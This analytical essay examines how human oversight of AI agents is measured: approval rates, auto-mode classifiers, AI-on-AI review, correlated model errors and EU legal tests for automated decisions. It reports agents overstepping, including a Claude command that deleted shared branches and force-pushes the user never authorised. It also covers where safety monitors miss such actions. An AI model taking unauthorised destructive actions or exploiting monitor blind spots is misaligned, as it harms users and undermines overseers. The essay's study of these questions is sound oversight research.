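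The averages also give each session equal weight, however many decisions it contains, just as the per-agent share in the previous section gave each agent equal weight. If people leave more of the execution decisions to Claude in long sessions, they make less than 20% of those decisions across all of Claude Code.

In the study, a typical session had about four turns. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, and occasionally more than 100, and Claude wrote about 2,400 words per turn. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

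Expertise makes a bigger difference. Claude rated each user's command of the task. Prompts from novices led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and prompts from experts to about 12 actions and 3,200 words, so the people best able to spot a mistake have more to read per prompt. Expert sessions also reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, more than twice as often as the 15% for novice sessions. This complicates the worry about unreviewed actions, but it doesn't show that checking less causes success, because experts may write prompts that leave less to go wrong. The study's data also can't show whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

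The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Scripts and schedules start those runs, and one would expect people to make the fewest decisions in them, so the 70% and 20% figures almost certainly overstate the share of decisions people make across Claude Code as a whole.

### Research that AI leads

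In September 2026 Anthropic applied the same kind of measurement to its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives three sets of figures, on how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) AI performs, how well people can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

In the best-known result, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's R&D work as of August 2026, according to the summary in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). More than 90% of the work is at the level of "AI collaborates" or higher. These levels come from an automation scale by the research group Epoch AI. AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs.

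The 26% therefore measures how the work is divided, and its definition includes human approval. If Anthropic applied that definition strictly, a person approved the outputs of all the work in the 26%. A headline such as "AI does a quarter of Anthropic's research unsupervised" would contradict the definition.

Approval may involve little review. Bodkin and colleagues object that the definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. They also cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny places Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4". On the third step, people manage by exception only. This is escalation, which is hard to reconcile with a person supervising and approving each piece of work. The two descriptions could apply to different teams, or one of them could be overstated.

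The figure of 26% for work led by AI also depends on how much each task contributes to the total. Ten small bug fixes and one new training method could be counted as eleven equal tasks, or weighted by the hours they would have taken a person or by how much they changed the final model. The share that AI leads could differ greatly between these three methods.

The 26% is also compatible with the tiny number of transcripts that Anthropic's safety staff review each week. That number excludes engineers' approvals of their own agents' output, and a safety reviewer who reads a flagged transcript is not approving research.

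Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI systems, already had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they were the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

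METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. These estimates do not test the 26% figure, and METR's list of the data it examined includes no measure of human review.

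The public can't retrace how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with access to the unredacted evidence, METR thought that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

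This arrangement is better than relying on the company's word alone. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but said publicly that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so the access didn't oblige it to agree with Anthropic. An outside check of the oversight figures could work the same way. Readers would learn whether the evaluators believed the figures, though they might have to take the evidence on trust.

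### Agent time and interventions

OpenAI measures how long its agents run. Its *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. If ten researchers work eight hours each, the ratio implies 248 agent hours alongside their 80 human hours. One agent per researcher, running day and night, would nearly produce this ratio, since each agent would add three agent-workdays every 24 hours. Three agents per researcher running only in office hours would add the same number of hours and be much easier to watch.

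The figure measures only running time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote in Fortune that agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day, but running time can't support that claim because it doesn't measure output. An agent that spends six hours repeating a failed test adds six hours to the total but produces no research. A faster model that did the same job in half the time would lower the ratio while producing just as much. The ratio of agent time to human time also doesn't show how the humans spent their time, so they may have read the agents' output all day or not at all.

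A second OpenAI result comes closer to measuring oversight. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI estimated each task's difficulty by how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the task had succeeded. The data covers January to July 2026 and excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine.

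OpenAI presents this as evidence that agents still need a good deal of human steering, which seems right. But it is a poor measure of review, because a researcher who glances at an error message and types "try again" counts as having intervened. Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest available proxy for how well staff understand the code, but point out that it can't distinguish people who do from people who only react to failures.

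The restriction to successful tasks also makes the September figure hard to compare with the one that followed. In November, OpenAI said that agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If the 46% is a share of all tasks, the other 54% includes both tasks that succeeded with help and tasks that failed regardless.

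If 80% of the tasks eventually succeeded, 34% of all tasks succeeded with help, or 43% of the successes. If only 60% succeeded, 14% of all tasks succeeded with help, or 23% of the successes. The 46% that succeeded without help is therefore consistent with very different answers to the question OpenAI had asked in September. That figure also includes shorter tasks, and it is an average across kinds of work with very different success rates. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

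OpenAI says it counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build the organisation's infrastructure. It also says the usage figures cover most but not all of its coding agents, because the tools keep changing. Use is very uneven. The median member, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. An average of 3.1 agent-workdays could therefore come from a minority running far more agents than they can follow and a majority running a manageable number.

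### Reviews that get thinner

Anyone can read the reviews in public code projects, unlike those behind company figures. Bodkin and colleagues used these public reviews to study leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, and found that the projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate of comments was far lower still for automated "fleet" accounts, which submit changes in bulk.

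A project's unreviewed share can stay the same while its pull requests get larger and reviewers comment less on each one. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests in January, containing 20,000 lines of code. People review 80 of them and leave 200 comments. In June it receives 300, containing 120,000 lines, and people review 240 and leave 300 comments. The unreviewed share is 20% in both months, but the average pull request has doubled in length and the number of comments per reviewed pull request has halved.

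| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 300 |
| Reviewed by a person | 80 | 240 |
| Unreviewed share | 20% | 20% |
| Lines of code | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Human comments | 200 | 300 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 10 | 2.5 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how coverage can hold steady while attention to each line drops. In June, the project could truthfully report that it still reviewed four out of five changes and that its reviewers were writing more comments than ever, even though they were writing only a quarter as many comments per line of code as in January.

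Comments are an imperfect sign of attention. Overwhelmed reviewers would be expected to comment less, but comments may also have fallen because AI tools caught the small mistakes before a person looked, or because the extra lines were tests and other repetitive material that needs little discussion. Bulk accounts might mostly submit routine updates, in which case a low rate for them would be sensible. Because a count of comments isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to question the people responsible about what they have built.

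It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to the private code of AI companies, where pay, deadlines and tools are different. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. That figure measures authorship, and people could in principle review every line. Bodkin and colleagues quote some testimony that this isn't happening, such as the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam's remark that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One researcher's habits don't establish how common this is, but nobody could tell from the company figures above whether many others work the same way.

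### What online platforms declare

The figures so far all concern agents, mostly in programming. Since 2023, the EU has also collected data on a much older kind of automated decision, content moderation. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they suspended an account, removed a post or made it harder to find. Platforms must send a copy of each explanation, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. For each statement, the platform declares whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated, and separately whether software detected the content.

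Each restriction counts as one unit, which is closer to a decided claim at the benefits office than to a tool call. Anyone can work out the share of fully automated decisions for a given platform and period. But that share depends on how the platform labels its decisions, and the right label isn't always obvious.

Suppose a moderator watches a video and decides that it breaks the rules, and software then finds and removes 9,999 copies. If the platform declares the removal of each copy as fully automated, its fully automated share is 99.99%. Another platform could handle the video in the same way but declare those removals as partially automated, because a person judged the content, and its share would be 0%. "Partially automated" can also cover both a moderator who studied a post for five minutes and one who confirmed the software's decision in two seconds.

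Even if every label were accurate, the database would cover only part of moderation. When software examines a post and leaves it up, the platform restricts nothing and so files no statement of reasons. Software could clear a billion posts without human review, and the platform's share of fully automated decisions in the database would not change. The share also doesn't measure how often the automated decisions were right. A platform with a high share may have excellent software or too few moderators, or it may report its use of automation more candidly than other platforms do.

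### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

As the table shows, the 73% figure for Anthropic's API customers and the 20% of execution decisions made by Claude Code users measure different things, so they don't establish that API customers supervise their agents far better than Claude Code users do.

| Source | Figure | Unit | What counts as human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | 73% | Tool call | A person appears to be in the loop in some way |
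| Anthropic, Claude Code | About 20%, rising to over 40% | Session | None for individual actions (full auto-approve) |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 5%, rising to around 9% | Turn | The user interrupts |
| Anthropic, Claude Code decisions | 70% and 20% | Decision, averaged over sessions | The user made the decision |
| Anthropic, internal | 26% led by Claude | R&D work | A person supervises and approves outputs |
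| OpenAI | 3.1 | Agent-workday per human workday | None |
| OpenAI | Over half | Successful 4–8 hour task | At least one intervention |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Falling | Comments per line of code | A person wrote a comment |

A high number is a good sign in some rows, a bad sign in others, and could be either in several. The figures cannot be converted into one another. Converting the 73% of tool calls into a share of decisions, for example, would require knowing how many calls each decision took and which of those calls the person saw, and none of the studies recorded both.

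Comparing a measure with its own past values is safer, as long as the same kind of people are doing the same kind of work. That condition is hard to meet at the moment. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic lists this as one possible reason Claude Code's longest turns got shorter around then.

The figures also don't measure how closely a person reviewed the work. For example, a programmer asks an agent for a new feature, chooses the overall design and switches on auto-approve. The agent works for four turns and makes 40 tool calls. The programmer interrupts once because it seems stuck, then reads the finished pull request closely for an hour and accepts it without comment. By the measures in the table, a person was in the loop, the session ran on auto-approve, the user interrupted one turn in four and made most of the planning decisions, the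 task needed an intervention, a person approved the output, and the reviewer wrote no comments. All of these entries would be the same if the programmer had accepted the pull request without opening it.

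## Approving each action, monitoring, and review by another AI

A programmer can accept a pull request without opening it, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean weaker oversight. The effect depends on which problems people caught when approving actions and on what replaces those approvals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor built around AI agents, have each replaced many of their agents' approval prompts with checks by another AI model. This raises the share of actions that no person reviews, but Anthropic argues that the change made its product safer.

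### One command, three arrangements

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, stored on a programmer's own computer or on a server the team shares. Claude listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only those on their own computer.

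Under prior approval, Claude writes the command to delete the branches, then stops and shows it to the user. The command gives a pattern rather than a list of branches, so the user has to work out which ones it matches before accepting or refusing. This gives the most protection if the user reads carefully, because nothing has been deleted yet. But the prompt looks much like the dozens before it, so the user may not read it carefully.

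Under monitoring, the command runs as soon as Claude has written it. A user who spots it in the log is too late to stop it, because interrupting Claude prevents only later actions. The user could have interrupted a minute earlier, after noticing that Claude was listing the server's branches instead of the local ones. Monitoring therefore works only while someone is watching, and it works best on mistakes that build up slowly or are easy to undo.

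With AI review, a second model called a classifier checks the command before it runs. It blocks the deletion because the request was vague and the action is destructive and irreversible. Claude gets the refusal and looks for a safer approach, perhaps by asking which branches the user meant. If Claude finds one by itself, the user may never look at the blocked command, and the branches survive without any human review.

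### Why Anthropic replaced the prompt

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, its version of AI review, it reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve.

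The percentage alone doesn't prove this, since careful users would also accept nearly every prompt if nearly every command were harmless. Anthropic grants that most prompts probably are for safe, routine commands. It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they can say no when they engage. But people may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, and they seldom have a reason like that to reject a routine command.

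Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts weren't working. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. Without auto mode, these users would often have let actions run with no check at all.

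Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

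The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A programmer who might wipe out a real database has more reason to read, so 13.6% could be too low for people at work. The figure would have to be more than six times as high to change which side did better.

Having one of these testers review the commands that auto mode's classifier let through would have added very little. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%).

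Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, auto mode's percentage would be lower if the systems flagged more trivial behaviour in that mode, even with the same amount of harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant prompting but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

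### What the classifier checks

Many actions never reach the classifier, including reads, searches, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at greater length about the actions the first flagged and clears most of them. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

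The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of the tool calls, since a file or web page could contain hostile instructions. With both removed, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If Claude tries to cancel job "abc123", for example, the classifier may be unable to determine whether Claude looked up that ID or made it up.

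At launch, Anthropic reported that the full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, and 17% of 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user had authorised. The first stage alone missed fewer (1.8% and 6.6%), so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer wrong blocks.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it was drawn from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise a force-push, a command that can overwrite the shared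 history of the code. Outside testing has also found weaknesses in such monitoring.

When auto mode blocks an action, the block goes back to Claude first, and Claude Code returns to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A run with no person attached usually has nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*. Auto mode also nudges Claude not to stop for clarifying questions, which removes some of the pauses when a user on full auto-approve could still have given direction. Auto mode therefore involves a person less than the word "escalation" suggests. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that real customers use).

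Cursor's Auto-review works in a similar way, but its classifier can open files before deciding, because a command that runs a script may not show what the script does. According to company figures in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Only a small share of all actions reaches the classifier, because allowlists and restricted environments (sandboxes) cover many of the others.

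These figures measure how often Cursor's classifier interrupts work, so a classifier that approved everything would score 0% on both. Cursor also tested for misses, using 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' sessions along with invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate.

### When less human review catches more

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A tired person who has to approve each action catches 20 of the harmful ones and misses the other 80.

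Now suppose a classifier flags 500 actions, or 5%, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. A person reviews only those 500 and, being less tired, catches 72 of the 90 harmful actions, or 80%. The classifier missed 10 harmful actions and the person let 18 through, so 28 errors escape. The unreviewed share has risen from 0% to 95%, while escaped errors have fallen from 80 to 28.

A worse classifier reverses the result. The table keeps the number of flagged actions at 500 and changes only how many harmful actions the classifier misses.

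| Harmful actions the classifier misses | Caught by the person | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 28 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 20 | 80 |
| 90% | 8 | 92 |

At a miss rate of 75%, the two arrangements are equally good, and above that the tired person does better. The general rule is:

**break-even miss rate = 1 − (catch rate when reviewing everything / catch rate when reviewing flagged actions)**

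The break-even point here is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. If the person reviewing every action were alert enough to catch 60% of the harmful ones, it would drop to 25%. If they caught 80% in both arrangements, a classifier that missed any harmful actions would make matters worse.

So the gain depends on people paying more attention when they get fewer requests. If the person still caught only 20% of the harmful actions among the 500, 82 errors would go uncaught, slightly more than if the person had to approve every action. Auto mode depends less on people's attention, since the classifier's block holds whether or not anyone looks at it.

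The example treats all errors as equally bad, but the 10 the classifier missed might do more damage than all the others. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the need for automated monitoring to the stakes of an action, whether it can be reversed, and how much the agent is designed to be able to do. It also warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

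The number of actions may also grow, because people who spend less time approving can run more agents. At 28 escaped errors per 10,000 actions, the number of escaped errors would pass 80 if agents took about 2.9 times as many actions. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. This is far less than a 2.9-fold increase, though actions may have grown faster than pull requests.

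### Whether to require approval

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that it was too early for rules to require specific forms of human involvement, such as approval of every action. It noted that experienced users shift from approving each step to monitoring, and that step-by-step approval becomes impractical on long tasks. It concluded that such requirements would add friction without necessarily improving safety, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively.

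The shift to monitoring is weak support for that conclusion, because people's habits don't show what is safe. Many of Anthropic's users also chose to bypass permission prompts altogether. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower or look different outside software, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it. The argument against requiring approval of every step is therefore stronger for programming than for medicine or law.

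Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, dispute that people will stay in a position to intervene. They argue that oversight requires sustained attention, an up-to-date grasp of what the agent is doing, and enough skill to judge the work, and that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of automation wears these abilities down.

They also assume that present agents make this worse. The user must pursue a goal, approve actions and foresee harm all at once, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Companies may then treat the approvals as a sign of success and use them in training. If a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed plan, that training could make the next model produce more plans like it.

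If this is right, a working stop button isn't enough. After a year of watching an agent write code, a programmer might see that something is wrong but no longer understand the code well enough to know what to do about it.

Mitchell and her co-authors don't defend approval of every action either, and they list repeated prompts among the causes of fatigue. They would keep approval for consequential steps and have the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all its changes together. They also propose that people sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the task without AI. Their main disagreement with Anthropic is over how much support developers and employers owe people before relying on them to intervene.

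Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people have to authorise an agent's actions rather than just evaluate search results, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that reading explanations uses the attention that people are already running out of, and that no interface can fix a work session that is too long. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' approval would carry tired users' judgement into the models.

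The evidence for these premises is uneven. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about attention, but it happened within single sessions, so a break might reverse it. For the separate claim that people lose skill over months, Mitchell and colleagues draw largely on research into other kinds of AI use and automation, and on people's own reports. They call the training loop "potential" and don't show that it has happened.

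In an earlier paper with two of the same authors, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent. Anthropic's experiment is a counterexample to the simplest version of this claim, since far fewer dangerous commands got through when software took over the approvals. But the experiment compared auto mode with people clicking through a stream of prompts, an arrangement both sides criticise. It didn't test rested reviewers who saw only a few consequential actions, so it can't show whether auto mode would beat the kind of oversight that Mitchell and her co-authors propose.

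### A separate column for AI review

According to OpenAI's documentation, an agent using Auto-review needs approval for the same actions as before, but another AI model, instead of a person, decides whether to give it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates replacing human approval with review by another AI, with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox that restricts what the agent can reach, and needed no approval. Under manual approval, the agent would have stopped for a person before each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

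| How the 10,000 actions were handled | Manual approval | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox only | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| AI reviewer only | 0 | 717 |
| Sent to a person | 720 | 3 |
| Unreviewed share, if the person reviews everything sent | 92.8% | 99.97% |

If OpenAI counted AI review as review, the unreviewed share would be 92.8% in both columns, and readers could not tell that people had almost disappeared from the process. Publishing only the 99.97% would hide the fact that software had checked 720 of the actions. A company should therefore give all three counts, the reviewing model's name, and its rates of missed and wrongly blocked actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, but Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee security and never receives harmful actions taken inside the sandbox.

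AI review also needs its own column because the acting model and the reviewing model may make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

**both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))**

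Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the weaker model also makes every error the better one makes, 5% get past both. The weaker model then catches none of the false claims that the better one misses, even though each model is as accurate as before.

One remedy is to use a reviewer from a different family of models. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. In the example, these correlations give 2.9% and 2.2%, so changing families removes only part of the overlap. In their actual tests, the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, this rate was slightly higher across families. The models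 were judging fixed claims, and the overlap may be larger when one model judges another's output.

As models improve, each may make fewer errors, but a second model may also catch a smaller proportion of them because the two are more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

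Auto mode has trouble judging what a user has consented to, and two models could easily make the same mistake about this. If Claude takes "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, a classifier built on another Claude model may too. Hiding Claude's explanations from the classifier stops Claude from persuading it, but the classifier can still misread the user's words on its own.

The same doubt applies to AI review of finished code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But Anthropic describes those bugs as its engineers' mistakes, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. The reviewer may catch a smaller share of the bugs Claude writes.

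## When the law treats a person as having decided

A company that publishes its own statistics can choose whether a check by a second AI model counts as review. It has less choice when its software makes decisions about people, because several legal duties depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated. Courts and regulators therefore need their own definition of review, or a company could escape those duties by having an employee click to approve every case.

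The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Article 22 covers decisions about individual people, so it can apply to the refusal of a benefits claim but not to most of a coding agent's tool calls.

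Article 22 is worded as a right, but it works as a prohibition that applies without anyone invoking it. A decision is exempt if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 therefore does not apply when an employee takes a real part in a decision before it is final. If an employee steps in only later, at the affected person's request, the decision still counts as solely automated, and the employee's intervention is a safeguard.

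### A score that counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

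The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score. Software alone produced the score, so the decision was solely automated. The effect on the applicant was significant because, according to the referring German court, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself the decision.

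The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it reached the score, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it.

The ruling matters for override rights because the result would have been the same even if the bank's staff had been free to lend to anyone. The judges looked at how closely refusals followed scores, which is close to looking at an override rate, and didn't examine what the staff read or how long they took. Like any low override rate, that pattern doesn't show whether the staff read the files.

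"Almost all" is also imprecise, and any percentage depends on which cases one counts. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank. It refuses 98 of the 100 with low scores and, for other reasons, 200 of the 900 with good scores. The bank could truthfully report that its staff departed from the score in 202 of 1,000 cases, or about 20%. But applicants with low scores, the group covered by the German court's finding, had a 98% chance of refusal.

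### What Uber's reviewers had done

Two Dutch courts applied Article 22 to the same group of human reviewers and reached opposite conclusions. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and the drivers demanded the information that the GDPR grants people about solely automated decisions. Uber replied that software only detected possible fraud, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before it closed an account. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, by the law firm De Clercq, reports that the district court relied on this explanation in 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention".

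On appeal in April 2023, the judges wanted evidence of what Uber's risk team in Kraków had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that Uber described the team's manual investigations but failed to show that they were much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. It also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its final decision on that conversation.

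According to the labour lawyer Hiessl in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, the appeal court required the person involved to be sufficiently qualified, informed and competent to make a decision that considers all the relevant information. The court started from guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities, which require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, adds from the same guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision.

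The burden of proof mattered as much as the standard. Drivers know whether anyone contacted them, but they can't know what happens inside an office in Kraków. Hiessl explains that the drivers only needed a plausible initial case, at least under Dutch procedure, and Uber then had to rebut it with strong evidence. A company in this position needs records of its reviews, because a written procedure that requires two people to agree is good evidence that they had a right to override but rather poor evidence that they used it.

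Other European decisions that Hiessl collects help mark the boundary. The food delivery company Glovo told the Italian data protection authority that people had set its algorithm's parameters in advance and could correct its results. The authority rejected this defence, and the corrections affected only a small minority of riders. But a German court held that the employee feedback drafted by software at an Amazon warehouse was only a suggestion, which supervisors were free to use or ignore, so the feedback process as a whole fell outside Article 22.

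The Amsterdam appeal court reached a similar result for one system at Ola, another ride-hailing company. The system notified staff of irregularities that might indicate a safety problem, and a person then checked by phone. But the court counted Ola's and Uber's software for matching drivers with passengers and for setting fares as solely automated. The district court had found most such decisions too minor for Article 22, whereas the appeal court thought they determined whether a driver could earn a living. Both courts relied on the same guidelines, so a company can't easily predict which of its decisions need a human reviewer.

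Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying with the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in a separate case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French authority that cooperated on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

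Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. The fine rests on the authority's finding that there were no reviewers at all, whereas the judges in the 2023 ruling accepted that reviewers might exist and still treated the decisions as solely automated.

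### The UK and California tests

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, subject to a vote in Parliament, that declare whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement.

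Most of the detail comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March. One of the draft's criteria, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, is that reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because that work happens before there is a real case to decide, and Glovo got the same answer in Italy.

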